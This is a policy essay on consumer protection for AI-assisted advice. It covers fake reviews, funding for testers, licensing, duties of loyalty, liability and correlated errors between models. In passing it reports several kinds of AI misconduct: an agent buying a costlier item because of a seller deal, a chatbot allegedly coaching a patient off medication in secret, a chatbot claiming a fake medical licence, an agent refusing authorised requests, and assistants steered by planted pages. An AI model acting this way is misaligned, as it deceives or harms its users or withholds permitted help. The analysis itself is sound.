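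The rule is aimed mainly at businesses that create or buy fakes, and a platform that merely hosts them is generally not liable. In Britain, by contrast, the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act has since April 2025 required anyone who publishes reviews to take reasonable and proportionate steps to prevent and remove fake ones. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover without first going to court. This addresses the incentive in Chiba-Okabe and Plotkin's model, because a platform that neglects its ratings now risks a fine larger than its earnings from the extra sales.

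Regulators have moved more slowly than the fake-review trade. The CMA began investigating fake reviews in May 2020, but Google did not formally commit to doing more about them until January 2025, and Amazon not until June 2025. The FTC sent warning letters to ten companies in December 2025, more than a year after its rule took effect. Italy's competition authority fined Trustpilot $4.6 million in March 2026 for misleading customers about its services and not checking whether reviews were genuine.

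Large fines also do little to deter sellers the regulator can't reach. A study by He and colleagues found trademark records for about 70% of its products, and 84% of those belonged to sellers in China. An American regulator would have trouble collecting $50,000 from a small company in Shenzhen that can start again under another name. Amazon can withhold that company's payments and remove its listings, so making platforms responsible is probably more effective.

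### Who pays for the next test?

Suppose it costs $100,000 to test washing machines properly, and one in 100 visitors to the tester's website buys a $40 subscription. The tester needs 250,000 visitors to cover the cost. If assistants pass on the results and half of those visitors no longer come to the site, the tester loses $50,000, even if more people than ever are using its findings. It will probably test fewer washing machines next year, and assistants will have fewer test results to use.

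Visits to websites seem to be falling. Pew tracked the web browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025. When a search results page had an AI summary, they clicked on an ordinary result 8% of the time, compared with 15% when there was no summary. They clicked on a link inside the summary 1% of the time. Summaries appear more often for some kinds of question than others, so they may not explain the whole gap. People Inc., an American magazine publisher whose websites review household products, said in late 2025 that Google searches supplied 24% of its traffic, down from 54% two years earlier.

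People also appear to contribute less when AI can answer questions for them. Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024) found that activity on Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions, fell by about a quarter in the six months after ChatGPT's release, compared with similar Russian and Chinese sites where ChatGPT was less accessible.

Reviews have held up better so far. Daily reviews on Trustpilot increased moderately during 2023 and 2024. *New ways we're protecting businesses on Maps* (Samantaray, 2026) reports that people posted more than 1 billion reviews on Google Maps in 2025. A programmer who gets an answer from ChatGPT no longer needs to post the question, but someone who uses ChatGPT to choose a restaurant may still have a bad meal to review. Many people also write reviews because a business or an app asks them to, which keeps the number of reviews up but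 gives businesses more influence over who writes them.

Product tests are more vulnerable because testers have to buy products such as washing machines. Consumer Reports in the United States, Which? in Britain and Stiftung Warentest in Germany all refuse advertising from the makers of the products they test. Consumer Reports and Which? rely heavily on subscriptions. Stiftung Warentest, which the West German government founded in 1964, gets most of its money from sales of its magazines and online results, and some from public funds.

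Subscriptions give a tester reason to serve its readers, but they also encourage it to put its results behind a paywall. Assistants that can't read those results may rely on free pages instead, including pages that sellers plant for them. A tester with falling subscriptions will also look for other income. Consumer Reports and Which? earn commissions when readers buy through some of their links, but they earn no commission when they advise a reader to keep an old washing machine. Which? and Stiftung Warentest charge manufacturers to display their logos after a good result. This conflict of interest is milder than that of a certifier hired by the manufacturer, because the tester chooses the products and the manufacturer can't take its business elsewhere. But the tester still earns no logo fees from a test if every product fails.

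Public funding suits test results well, since serving one more reader costs almost nothing and everyone could use the results for free, including through an assistant. But a government can cut the budget of a tester that embarrasses it, for example by criticising a state-owned railway or a subsidised pension. An endowment or a budget fixed for several years would make this harder. Without sales of its results to guide it, a publicly funded tester may also keep testing things that few people want to buy.

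AI companies have the clearest reason to pay for reviews and tests, because their assistants need fresh evidence. Reuters reported in 2024 that Google had agreed to pay about $60 million a year for access to posts on Reddit, a discussion site where many people ask what to buy. The people who wrote the posts don't receive that money, but a product tester could use such a payment to buy washing machines to test.

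Testers risk depending on a handful of customers, the assistant operators, several of which also sell advertising or products of their own. A tester that gets a third of its income from one operator would have reason to hesitate before reporting that the operator's assistant gives bad advice or that its smart speaker sounds terrible. Paying testers each time an assistant uses a result would also favour tests of popular gadgets over tests of products such as wheelchair ramps. A fund that collected fixed fees from all the large operators and divided them among testers would prevent any single operator from punishing a bad review, but someone independent of the operators would have to run it.

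Trustpilot is earning money from AI in a different way. In April 2026, according to BriefGlance, it launched tools that help businesses become more visible in AI answers. It sells these tools to the businesses that its users review.

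## Would licences and duties of loyalty work for AI advisers?

Customer reviews and product tests don't help much with advice that depends on a person's circumstances, such as whether to move a pension. For such advice, governments rely mainly on licences, which limit who may give it, and duties of loyalty, which limit what an adviser may do for personal gain. Financial advice provides the best evidence on both, because researchers can often find out how much each product cost the client and how much the adviser earned from it.

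### The case for licensing

In 1979 the economist Hayne Leland worked out when a minimum standard helps clients who can't judge quality. These clients pay every adviser the same price, based on average quality. The best advisers can earn more elsewhere, so they leave, which lowers average quality and then the price.

Suppose there are equal numbers of three kinds of adviser. Their advice is worth 20, 60 or 100 to a client, and they could earn 10, 50 or 75 in another job. If all of them give advice, clients will pay the average value of 60, so the best advisers leave. Clients then pay 40, and the middling ones leave too. Only the worst remain, and each creates a gain of 10. A licence that excludes the worst advisers raises the price to 80, so the other two kinds stay. With one adviser of each kind, the total gain rises from 10 to 35, of which the middling adviser contributes 10 and the best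 25.

But if the licence also excludes the middling advisers, the best can charge 100 instead of 80, and the total gain falls to 25. Leland concluded that a profession allowed to set its own standard would probably set it too high.

*Investment, Moral Hazard, and Occupational Licensing* (Shapiro, 1986) treats a licence as a training requirement, which makes professionals more likely to do good work. This benefits clients who care a lot about quality, at the expense of those who would have settled for something cheaper. If clients can already see how much training a professional has, a licence makes some people worse off and nobody better off.

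This reasoning applies only partly to AI assistants. Language models have passed medical and legal licensing exams since 2023, so an exam would exclude few leading models. But a licence could still give the operator something to lose.

### What licences cost

Kleiner and Soltas (2022) estimated the effects of licensing using occupations that some US states license and others don't. Licensing raised wages and reduced employment, and the net loss averaged 12% of the value that workers and customers gain from an occupation. Customers were willing to pay more for licensed work, which offset about 80% of the higher prices. The results looked better for occupations that more states license. Every state licenses doctors, so the study can't show what would happen without medical licences.

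*Consumer Protection in an Online World* (Farronato, Fradkin and colleagues, 2020) studied more than a million requests on an American website where people hire painters, plumbers and other home-service workers. A worker who uploads a licence gets a badge once the website has verified it, typically after about six days. The length of the delay was effectively random, so the researchers could measure the badge's effect by comparing how often customers hired a worker just before and just after the badge appeared. They found no detectable difference, whereas a first review clearly made customers more likely to hire a worker.

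In a separate survey of people who had recently paid for home improvements, fewer than 1% named a licence among their top three reasons for choosing someone. Only 61% were sure the person they hired had one.

Stricter rules raised the prices customers paid by about 3% for each standard deviation of strictness. One standard deviation is roughly the difference between an occupation that requires two exams and one that also requires five years of experience. For jobs likely to cost more than $1,000, the increase was about 21 percentage points larger, though this estimate is imprecise. Customers in stricter states gave no better ratings and were no more likely to use the website again.

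This evidence is weakest for the hidden defects that licences are supposed to prevent. Farronato and colleagues point out that a customer may not learn until much later that a roofer ignored basic safety measures. But most of the earlier research they reviewed, on dentists, electricians, accountants and others, found that stricter licensing either left quality unchanged or lowered it.

Another drawback of licensing is control by incumbents. Econlib's *Occupational Licensing* argues that licensing boards pursue unlicensed competitors more eagerly than they discipline their own members. In North Carolina, a board made up mostly of dentists told non-dentists to stop whitening teeth. The US Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that the board was not immune from antitrust law. A board of doctors that decides whether AI may give medical advice has a similar conflict of interest.

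### Licensed advisers with something to sell

In *The Market for Financial Advice*, Mullainathan, Noeth and Schoar (2012) sent trained undercover clients with different investment portfolios to financial advisers. Some clients had been chasing funds with high recent returns, which benefits advisers because frequent changes bring in fees. Others held a well-diversified set of low-fee index funds and needed almost no changes. Advisers encouraged the first group to keep chasing returns, and recommended actively managed funds with higher fees even to the second group.

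In testimony to the US House of Representatives, Schoar added that honest advisers may struggle to compete when clients are poorly informed, because other advisers can attract those clients with exaggerated claims.

Santosh Anagol, Shawn Cole and Shayak Sarkar (2017) sent undercover customers to life insurance agents in India. The agents overwhelmingly recommended whole-life policies, which combine insurance with savings and earned the agents high commissions. Customers could have done better by buying simple insurance and putting the rest of their money in a bank. Agents also went along with customers' mistaken beliefs about which policy they needed. When India required agents to disclose their commissions on one kind of policy, the agents recommended other products that had high commissions and no disclosure requirement.

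A licence protects clients only if someone takes it away from bad advisers. Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru (2019) studied the records of all registered US financial advisers from 2005 to 2015 and found that 7% had a history of misconduct. These advisers were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct. About half lost their jobs after misconduct, but many soon found work at other firms, often ones that already employed more offenders than usual. Anyone could look up an adviser's record free of charge, but some clients never did.

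Regulators could monitor AI operators more easily than hundreds of thousands of human advisers. But they might hesitate to ban an assistant that 100 million people use, so they would need penalties less drastic than revoking the operator's licence.

### Does a duty of loyalty improve the advice?

Brokers in the United States have often owed their clients weaker duties than registered investment advisers do. *Conflicting Interests and the Effect of Fiduciary Duty* (Egan, Ge and Tang, 2022) examines sales of variable annuities, which combine investments with insurance for retirement. Insurers usually pay brokers more for selling the expensive ones, and the study found that sales were four times as sensitive to brokers' interests as to investors'.

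In 2016 the US Department of Labor proposed holding brokers to a fiduciary standard, and sales of high-expense annuities then fell by 52%. An appeals court struck the rule down in 2018 before it fully took effect, so much of the fall came from firms preparing for it. Other market changes may also have contributed.

*Fiduciary Duty and the Market for Financial Advice* (Bhattacharya, Illanes and Padi, 2019) compares sales of deferred annuities in states whose courts held brokers to a fiduciary duty with sales in states whose courts did not. The duty raised clients' risk-adjusted returns by 0.25 percentage points, or $250 a year on $100,000 invested. It also reduced the entry of affected firms by 16%.

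A legal duty might keep some firms out of the market by adding paperwork, which burdens honest and dishonest firms alike. It might also make bad advice more expensive, for example by exposing firms to lawsuits, and so mainly discourage firms that depend on bad advice. Bhattacharya and colleagues found that both effects matter. The model in the version of their paper published in 2025 predicts that stricter duties would further improve the quality of advice.

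A strict duty might improve the advice but leave fewer assistants to choose from. The largest AI operators could spread the cost of compliance over millions of users, while a small company offering a specialised debt adviser could not.

### Britain's ban on commissions

Britain's Retail Distribution Review banned commissions on retail investment advice from the end of 2012, instead of only telling advisers not to let commissions influence their advice. Advisers who recommend these investments must now charge their clients directly, although commissions on mortgages and some kinds of insurance remain legal. The reform also required advisers to hold higher qualifications.

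A 2014 review by the consultancy Europe Economics found that sales of products that had paid high commissions fell. But the number of advisers also fell by nearly a quarter between the end of 2011 and early 2013, with the steepest drop at banks. The government's Financial Advice Market Review (2016) reported that about two-thirds of retail investment products sold in 2014–15 were bought without advice, up from around 40% before the ban. The share of advice firms that asked for a portfolio of more than £100,000 rose from 13% in 2013 to 32% in 2015.

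These figures don't show how much of the decline the ban caused, because the new qualifications also drove some advisers out and banks had other reasons to leave, including fines for bad sales. Some of the advice that disappeared was little more than a sales pitch. Still, people with small savings lost access. An adviser who spends several hours on a case might charge £1,000, which is 0.5% of a £200,000 portfolio but 10% of a £10,000 one. Commissions had hidden that cost and spread it across clients.

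This objection to a ban is weaker for AI. Human advice is too expensive for small savers because of the adviser's time, and an assistant can go through a pension statement for a tiny fraction of £1,000. Without commissions, operators would still have to fund their free plans, but they could use income from subscriptions or from advertising unrelated to the advice.

### When advisers disclose the conflict

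Disclosure is a milder remedy than a ban, but it can make human advice worse. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore asked people to estimate the value of coins in a jar they had seen only briefly and from a distance. Advisers who had examined the jar closely made suggestions. The researchers paid some advisers when the other person's estimate was accurate and others when it was high.

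Advisers who gained from high estimates suggested about $20 on average when their conflict of interest was secret and about $24 when it was disclosed. People who knew about the conflict discounted the advice more, but not enough. They made larger errors and earned less than people who didn't know. Cain and colleagues suggest that advisers exaggerated to make up for the expected discount, and that disclosure made them feel freer to mislead someone who had been warned.

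In later experiments with Sunita Sah, Cain and Loewenstein found that disclosure could make people trust an adviser less and still follow the advice more often, because refusing felt like an accusation. The effect weakened when people could decide in private. The pressure to comply is probably smaller with an assistant, since nobody has to refuse it face to face. In the book experiment, labelling the sponsored books also didn't make the assistants push them any harder. But the people who write an assistant's instructions might feel freer to write aggressive ones when sponsorship is labelled, and no experiment seems to have tested this.

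### What loyalty would forbid

Suppose someone asks an assistant where to borrow $5,000 for three years. One lender charges 9% and pays the assistant's operator nothing, while another charges 14% and pays the operator $150 for each customer. With equal monthly payments, the first loan costs about $724 in interest and the second about $1,152. Recommending the second loan would therefore earn the operator $150 but cost the user an extra $428. The table shows how three kinds of rule would treat that recommendation.

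| What the assistant does | Disclosure rule | Duty of loyalty | Ban on payments from lenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends the 14% loan because of the payment and doesn't mention it | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Recommends the 14% loan because of the payment but discloses it | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Recommends the 14% loan because the cheaper lender would reject this user, and discloses the payment | Allowed | Allowed if the user consents | Forbidden |

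The duty of loyalty is more flexible than a ban but harder to enforce. To tell the second case from the third, a regulator has to know whether the cheaper lender would have rejected the user. Loyalty also covers what the assistant leaves out. If the loan is for a dental bill and the dentist accepts interest-free instalments, an assistant that only compares lenders has served the user badly, even if it ranks the lenders fairly.

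An operator can breach a duty of loyalty without saying anything false. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) describes an agent that finds the same item for $425 and $450 and buys the more expensive one because of a deal with the seller. The user had set a limit of $500 and may be satisfied. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) distinguishes loyalty from helpfulness, since an agent can do what the user asked, as this one did, and still be disloyal.

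### Who would owe the duty?

The legal scholar Jack Balkin proposed in 2016 that the law treat companies such as Google and Facebook as "information fiduciaries". Like doctors and lawyers, these companies learn a lot about people who can't easily check how they use that information. Balkin's proposal would have barred them from using it against their users but still let them sell advertising.

Lina Khan and David Pozen objected in 2019 that directors of ad-funded companies already owe a duty to shareholders, who profit when users see more ads. They doubted that a company could be loyal to both users and shareholders when its business model puts their interests in conflict. They also feared that a vague duty of loyalty to users would make dominant companies look trustworthy and distract lawmakers from stronger measures, such as restricting targeted advertising or breaking the companies up.

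Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026) argue in *Designing Loyalty* that health care and finance companies already manage duties to patients or clients alongside duties to shareholders. This shows that the two can coexist in law, but not that a duty of loyalty works when most of a company's income depends on breaking it. The studies of brokers suggest that how advisers are paid matters a great deal, so an operator funded by subscriptions should find loyalty much easier than one funded by commissions.

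The proposal places the duty on the companies that develop and deploy an AI agent, because software can't own assets or pay damages. The companies would have to disclose payments that could influence the agent, and they could not steer users towards their own products or partners in ways that materially harm those users. They would need users' informed consent to use what they learn for anything beyond the task, and separate consent before certain high-stakes actions.

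The proposal covers only agents that users have authorised to act for them, starting with fields such as health and finance. This is cautious, but it leaves out an assistant that recommends the 14% loan and lets the user apply for it, even though the user loses the same $428.

Genasci Smith and colleagues also think private lawsuits would not be enough, because most users would never notice the disloyalty and few would sue over a small loss. If 100,000 borrowers each lost $428, the total would be $42.8 million, but hardly any would hire a lawyer. A regulator that can examine many cases at once is better placed to act.

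### Loyalty by contract

An operator could also promise loyalty voluntarily. *Loyal Agent Evals* (Greenwood, 2026) reviewed the consumer terms for Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok in April 2026. None of the operators accepted a duty of loyalty, and all left users with most of the risk of relying on the answers. Paying for a better plan generally didn't change this.

Greenwood's report is part of Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Loyal Agents*, a project with Consumer Reports to develop agents that serve the consumer's interests. He wrote a model contract that limits what the agent may do and forbids undisclosed payments from influencing its recommendations. He gave the contract's duties to GPT-4o mini and tested the model on 40 consumer scenarios. Another language model judged that it behaved properly in 33 of them. In some of the failures, GPT-4o mini refused requests the user had authorised.

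The agent also passed every test of whether a seller's payment would influence its choice, but only two of the 40 scenarios involved such a payment. The experiment is therefore better evidence of obedience and caution than of loyalty when a seller offers to pay. The agent had also been told to be loyal, and an operator that wants commissions can leave that instruction out.

Companies can adopt a duty of loyalty by contract now, without waiting for a legislature. But the companies that most need such a duty are the least likely to accept it. Greenwood points out that even Consumer Reports, which has published a standard for AI in consumer finance that addresses conflicts of interest, states in its user agreement that the agreement creates no fiduciary relationship.

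### The AI AGENT Act

The *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026), a bill before the US Senate, would make some of these duties compulsory. The June draft would give AI agents access to large online platforms, but the companies offering them would first have to register with the FTC. Agents would have to act with reasonable care, keep records for the user and avoid using personal data for advertising. Companies could not escape these duties through their terms of service, and the FTC would count each affected user as a separate violation when setting fines.

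The clause forbids conduct that benefits the "custodial user agent" to the user's detriment, but it defines that agent as software. Read literally, it doesn't cover the $150 that the lender pays the company. Courts might read the clause more broadly, and separate bans on foreseeable harm and on defying the user's reasonable expectations would probably cover the expensive loan. Naming the company in the clause would still be safer.

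The draft lets the FTC recognise an independent certifier as long as no single operator or platform provides most of its revenue. A certifier that earned a third of its income from each of three operators would still qualify.

Warner formally introduced the bill in July as S. 5051. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), the bill doesn't settle who pays when an agent misunderstands an instruction or a seller manipulates the agent, and it remains before a Senate committee.

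### Licensing the system, the operator or a person

A government could license an AI system for a particular task, as Utah has done in a pilot. The company Doctronic has used AI there since January 2026 to renew prescriptions for chronic conditions such as diabetes. Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State’s Regulatory Sandbox Program* (2026) explains that the system may renew only drugs that a licensed provider has already prescribed. Fortune (2026) reports that a doctor has to review the first 250 renewals in each category of medication, after which the company checks a random 10%.

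Doctronic said at the launch that its system matched doctors' decisions 99.2% of the time. In the first five months, however, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. At those rates, the AI would recommend about 720 renewals in 1,000 requests, and doctors would disagree with about 65. If the AI worked alone and someone checked 10% of cases afterwards, the checks would catch only six or seven of those 65.

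Disagreement doesn't always mean the AI was wrong, and Doctronic's own doctors did the reviews. In April, Utah's Medical Licensing Board urged the state to suspend the programme. Doctors have a professional interest in this, but the board's caution looks reasonable given the gap between the two sets of figures.

Utah could assess this system because its task is narrow. A general assistant might discuss tax returns, rashes and divorces, and its operator might update it often. If regulators licensed the operator, they would not have to approve each version separately.

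In the United States, robo-advisers, companies that manage people's savings by algorithm, already register as investment advisers and owe their clients a fiduciary duty, even though no person chooses the investments. It is less clear whether a general assistant falls under the same law, which covers people paid to advise on securities but exempts publishers of general commentary. Telling a user whether to sell shares to pay off a mortgage is personal advice, not general commentary, but a subscription that also covers recipes and holiday plans may not count as payment for advice on securities.

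The remaining option is to require a licensed person to take responsibility for the advice. This gives the client an identifiable person to sue, who usually has insurance, and existing law already covers negligent doctors. But if a doctor earns $150 an hour and spends two minutes on each answer, every answer costs $5. That may be cheap for a prescription, but few people would pay it for each follow-up question about a cough.

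The doctor may also stop reading carefully after approving hundreds of good answers. The doctor then mainly serves to take the blame, a role the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone". A reviewer needs enough time to disagree and an employer that doesn't punish disagreement.

### Who is liable today?

Companies can be liable for what their customer-service chatbots say. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a man after its chatbot wrongly told him he could apply for a bereavement discount after his flight. It rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) reports that courts, regulators and insurers are increasingly making businesses pay for such mistakes.

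The law is less settled for general assistants that give professional advice. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* (2026) describes a claim by the parents of Bowen Wan, who had epilepsy. They allege that GPT-4o drew up a 25-day schedule for her to come off her medication and advised her to keep this secret from her doctors. She later died. CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* reports another lawsuit, which accuses OpenAI of practising medicine without a licence.

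Utah's prescription system raises the same problem. A doctor who signs a prescription is normally responsible for it, but the health law professor Michelle Mello told Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that courts haven't decided whether an AI company has the same responsibility. Doctronic says it has malpractice insurance for its AI.

States have acted faster against chatbots that claim to be professionals. In May 2026, Pennsylvania sued the company behind Character.AI. The law firm McDermott's *Character flaw* calls the suit the first enforcement action to accuse a chatbot of practising medicine without a licence. According to New Hampshire Public Radio (2026), the state alleges that a chatbot told an investigator it was a licensed doctor and gave a fake licence number. Health Law Advisor reports that Oregon forbids AI to use nursing titles. Such rules stop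 AI from making dangerous false claims about its credentials, but they don't improve the advice of an assistant that makes no such claims.

A New York bill, S7263, would go much further. Yolin (2026) explains in *New York Bill Would Create Liability for Chatbot Proprietors Offering Professional Advice* that it would forbid chatbots to give "substantive" advice that would count as unlicensed practice if a person gave it. Users could sue the company that deploys the chatbot, even if the company had told them they were talking to an AI. In March 2026, the bill was awaiting a vote in the state Senate.

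Gonzalez (2026), in *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez on her bill to address AI Chatbots*, presents her bill as a law against impersonating professionals, but its ban would also cover chatbots that disclose that they are AI. Operators could comply most easily by having their chatbots stop answering many medical and legal questions. That would protect some people from bad advice, but others who can't afford a doctor or lawyer would get no advice at all.

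In 2024 the FTC used its powers over deceptive marketing to act against DoNotPay, a company offering legal help, for exaggerating what its advertised "robot lawyer" could do. Users of a general assistant may also lack the confidentiality that a lawyer provides. Greenwood describes a 2026 case in which a federal court found that attorney–client privilege did not protect materials a criminal defendant had prepared with Claude on his own initiative.

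The European Union's new product liability directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, explicitly treats software as a product. Someone injured by defective software can claim compensation without proving that its maker was careless. But it is unclear whether bad advice counts as a defect. In 2021 the EU's highest court ruled that a newspaper was not a defective product even though its health column had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours, instead of a few minutes. Courts will have to decide whether an assistant's answer is more like faulty software or the column. The directive covers death, injury and damage to property or data, but not purely financial losses, so the borrower who paid $428 too much could not claim under it.

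## Do competition and second opinions protect users?

Users who distrust an AI assistant can switch to another without waiting for a court or a regulator, because several rivals offer free plans and take a minute to try. If enough users left assistants that gave bad advice, operators would have to give good advice to keep their customers. AI also makes a second opinion almost free. A patient who might once have waited weeks and paid another dentist can show the first dentist's treatment plan to two assistants in minutes. If competition and second opinions worked well, licences and duties of loyalty would matter much less.

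### When a second opinion restrains an expert

In 1993 the economist Asher Wolinsky modelled a market in which clients can visit several experts. The experts have to solve any problem they take on, but they can exaggerate how serious it is.

In the earlier worked example, the small treatment costs the expert 2, the big one costs 6, and half of the clients need each. An expert who charges everyone a flat fee of 4 breaks even. Suppose each visit also costs the client 1 in time and travel, so going straight to this expert costs a total of 5. Now a rival offers to fix only small problems, for 2.50. A client who tries the rival first spends 3.50 if the problem is small, and 6 if it is big and the client then has to visit the expert. The average is 4.75, which is less than 5, so clients try the rival first.

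The flat-fee expert is left with the big problems and has to charge 6. Competition pushes the price of fixing a small problem down to about 2, and overcharging disappears. But clients now spend 3 on a small problem and 8 on a big one, or 5.50 on average. They are worse off than they were under the flat fee because half of them make two visits.

According to *Platforms, information asymmetry and leakage* (Christmann and Rösch, 2025), clients stay with the first expert if another visit costs more than the difference in treatment costs times the chance that the problem is small. In this example, that threshold is 4 × 0.5 = 2. An AI opinion costs far less, so consulting twice would waste almost nothing. But the assistant supplies only the opinion, so switching garages can still be expensive, for example when a car won't start and needs a tow.

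Laboratory evidence is fairly encouraging. In *Second opinions in markets for expert services*, Mimra, Rasch and Waibel (2016) found that overtreatment fell significantly when clients could pay for a second opinion. Clients got more second opinions when these were made cheaper, but overtreatment fell no further. The market as a whole gained only when second opinions were cheap, because otherwise clients spent too much on them.

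The Swiss dental experiment suggests why a second opinion can help. *Health Services as Credence Goods* (Gottschalk, Mimra and Waibel, 2017) found that the dentists' recommendations varied widely for the same healthy patient. If 28% of dentists recommend unnecessary treatment, two chosen at random will both do so only about 8% of the time. But dentists with earlier free appointments recommended unnecessary treatment more often, so a patient who picks whoever can see them soonest has worse odds.

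Telling an expert about another opinion is less useful than getting one. In *On the value of second opinions*, Bindra, Kerschbamer and colleagues (2021) sent undercover customers to 103 German computer repair shops with machines that wouldn't start because of damaged memory. Some customers said that another shop had diagnosed a hardware problem, and others added that the first shop had called it irreparable. Shops fixed the computer about as often whether customers mentioned an earlier opinion (74%) or not (76%). They charged 189 euros on average when customers mentioned no earlier opinion, 212 when customers reported a correct diagnosis and 242 when customers also falsely claimed that the fault was irreparable. Only the last increase was statistically significant.

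Bindra and colleagues suggest that shops expected a customer on a second visit to accept any offer. A false diagnosis may also have made the customer seem ignorant, as a wrong guess from a website did in the laptop experiment. None of the customers compared two quotes and chose the better one, so the experiment gives a reason not to mention a second opinion to a shop but little evidence about whether using one helps.

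A second opinion can also make clients too suspicious. In Schneider, Meub and Bizer's *Consumer Information in a Market for Expert Services* (2016), clients received an unreliable signal of how serious their problem was, and they were generally reluctant to accept expensive recommendations. Similarly, an assistant that wrongly reassures a patient could lead them to refuse expensive treatment that their dentist was right to recommend.

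### Who pays for the diagnosis?

A client can take one expert's careful diagnosis to a cheaper rival. Suppose a garage spends $80 finding a fault and recovers the money through the price of the repair. Another garage can skip the search and charge $60 less. If enough customers switch after the diagnosis, the first garage has to charge for it separately or stop being careful. Wolinsky and Wolfgang Pesendorfer modelled a related problem in 2003 and found that when clients can't see how much effort goes into a diagnosis, price competition leads to too little of it. In their model, limiting price competition made the market more efficient.

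In an experiment reported in *Price competition and reputation in credence goods markets*, Mimra, Rasch and Waibel (2013) also found significantly more fraud when experts competed on price than when prices were fixed. In the student experiment, too, markets with no rule did slightly worse with competition than without it. Competition rewards experts for what clients can see, such as a low price.

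More accurate diagnosis doesn't necessarily solve this. Baumann and Rasch (2024), in *Second Opinions and Diagnostic Uncertainty in Expert Markets*, model experts who sometimes make honest mistakes. They find that when experts can misdiagnose minor problems, an increase in fraudulent recommendations of major treatment can offset an improvement in diagnosis.

AI assistants also face a free-riding problem. A user can ask one assistant to compare boilers and then buy the best one elsewhere. An operator paid only for completed sales earns nothing from this work, so it has reason to hurry the user towards a purchase. Christmann and Rösch find that subscriptions work better than transaction fees when clients mainly struggle to know what they need, because the platform earns money from the matching even if the client buys elsewhere.

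### Mistakes that users never see

Users can punish bad advice only if they notice it. Suppose an assistant gives someone ten important recommendations a year, 30% of them are bad, and the user discovers 5% of the bad ones. The user then notices a bad recommendation about once every seven years. With a much better assistant, whose recommendations are bad only 10% of the time, the user would notice one every twenty years. Both are too rare for anyone to choose between assistants based on the bad recommendations they notice.

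Users do notice whether answers are quick, clear and pleasant. Competition should improve all of these, and restaurant tips too. But with credence goods, an operator could lose users by telling them that a supplement is useless and keep them by recommending one. Even the AI clients in Erlei and Meub's markets kept buying from dishonest experts.

### Two assistants with the same mistake

Asking a second assistant at the same time can reveal bad advice before the user acts on it, but only if the two assistants make different mistakes. If each gives bad advice 30% of the time and their errors are independent, both do so 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of the time. If their errors always coincide, both give bad advice 30% of the time and the second assistant adds no protection.

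Between these extremes, the chance that both assistants are wrong depends on the correlation ρ between their errors, which is 0 when the errors are independent and 1 when they always coincide. For error rates p₁ and p₂, the chance is p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)]. If both rates are 30% and the correlation is 0.5, this is 0.09 + 0.5 × 0.21 = 19.5%.

Researchers have measured the correlation on questions with known answers. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) found an average of about 0.25 among 15 downloadable models judging whether claims were true. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found 0.33 to 0.39 among nine models from seven developers judging how pairs of sentences relate. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) found 0.46 among 15 newer models on a mix of maths, science and general knowledge, and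 0.38 on a harder test. The table applies some of these figures to the example.

| Correlation of errors | Both give bad advice | Second gives good advice when the first is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 9% | 70% |
| 0.25 (Gorbett and colleagues) | 14% | 53% |
| 0.39 (Kohli, highest) | 17% | 43% |
| 0.46 (Chen, highest) | 19% | 38% |
| 0.5 | 19.5% | 35% |
| 1 (errors coincide) | 30% | 0% |

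So a second assistant would catch between a third and a half of the first one's mistakes, which is well worth five minutes before an expensive repair. But when the two disagree, the user still has to work out which is right. If both are equally reliable, the first assistant will be right in half of the cases where exactly one is wrong.

Choosing an assistant from a different company helps only a little. In Chen's easier test, the correlation was 0.53 for models from the same developer and 0.46 for models from different ones. Gorbett and colleagues also found lower correlations between model families, but hardly any difference in how often two models accepted the same false claim. Each model's accuracy matters more. Two assistants that are each wrong 20% of the time, and whose errors have a correlation of 0.25, are both wrong in 8% of cases, compared with 9% for two fully independent assistants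 that are each wrong 30% of the time.

Two wrong answers can alert the user if they differ, but models often give the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from guessing. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time.

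Adding more assistants has the same limit. Kohli estimates that the nine models carried about as much information as two independent votes. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time, compared with the 99.99% expected from independent votes. (A few of these errors are debatable, because the right answer was the majority view of 100 people, who sometimes disagreed.) On Colombian law, a majority vote of 15 models scored 84%, while the best single model scored 91%. A user is probably better off relying on the most accurate assistant available and treating a disagreement with another assistant as a reason to ask a professional.

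These were mostly exam questions, and recommendations could be more or less correlated than the answers to them. Assistants that search the web may find the same planted page, as ChatGPT and Google's AI did with the one about the hot-dog champion. Second opinions offer the least protection against a sponsor that can afford to pay every operator. If one lender pays both operators, the two assistants will agree on the expensive loan, but if rival lenders pay them, each assistant will favour a different loan and the user has a chance to notice.

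### Can a shop shut out the buyer's agent?

An agent can compare shops only if they let it in. Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI search company whose Comet browser has an agent that can shop on Amazon through the customer's account. In March 2026 a court ordered Perplexity to keep the agent out. An appeals court lifted the order on 4 August. According to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026), the appeals court said that such a ban "would impair consumer choice".

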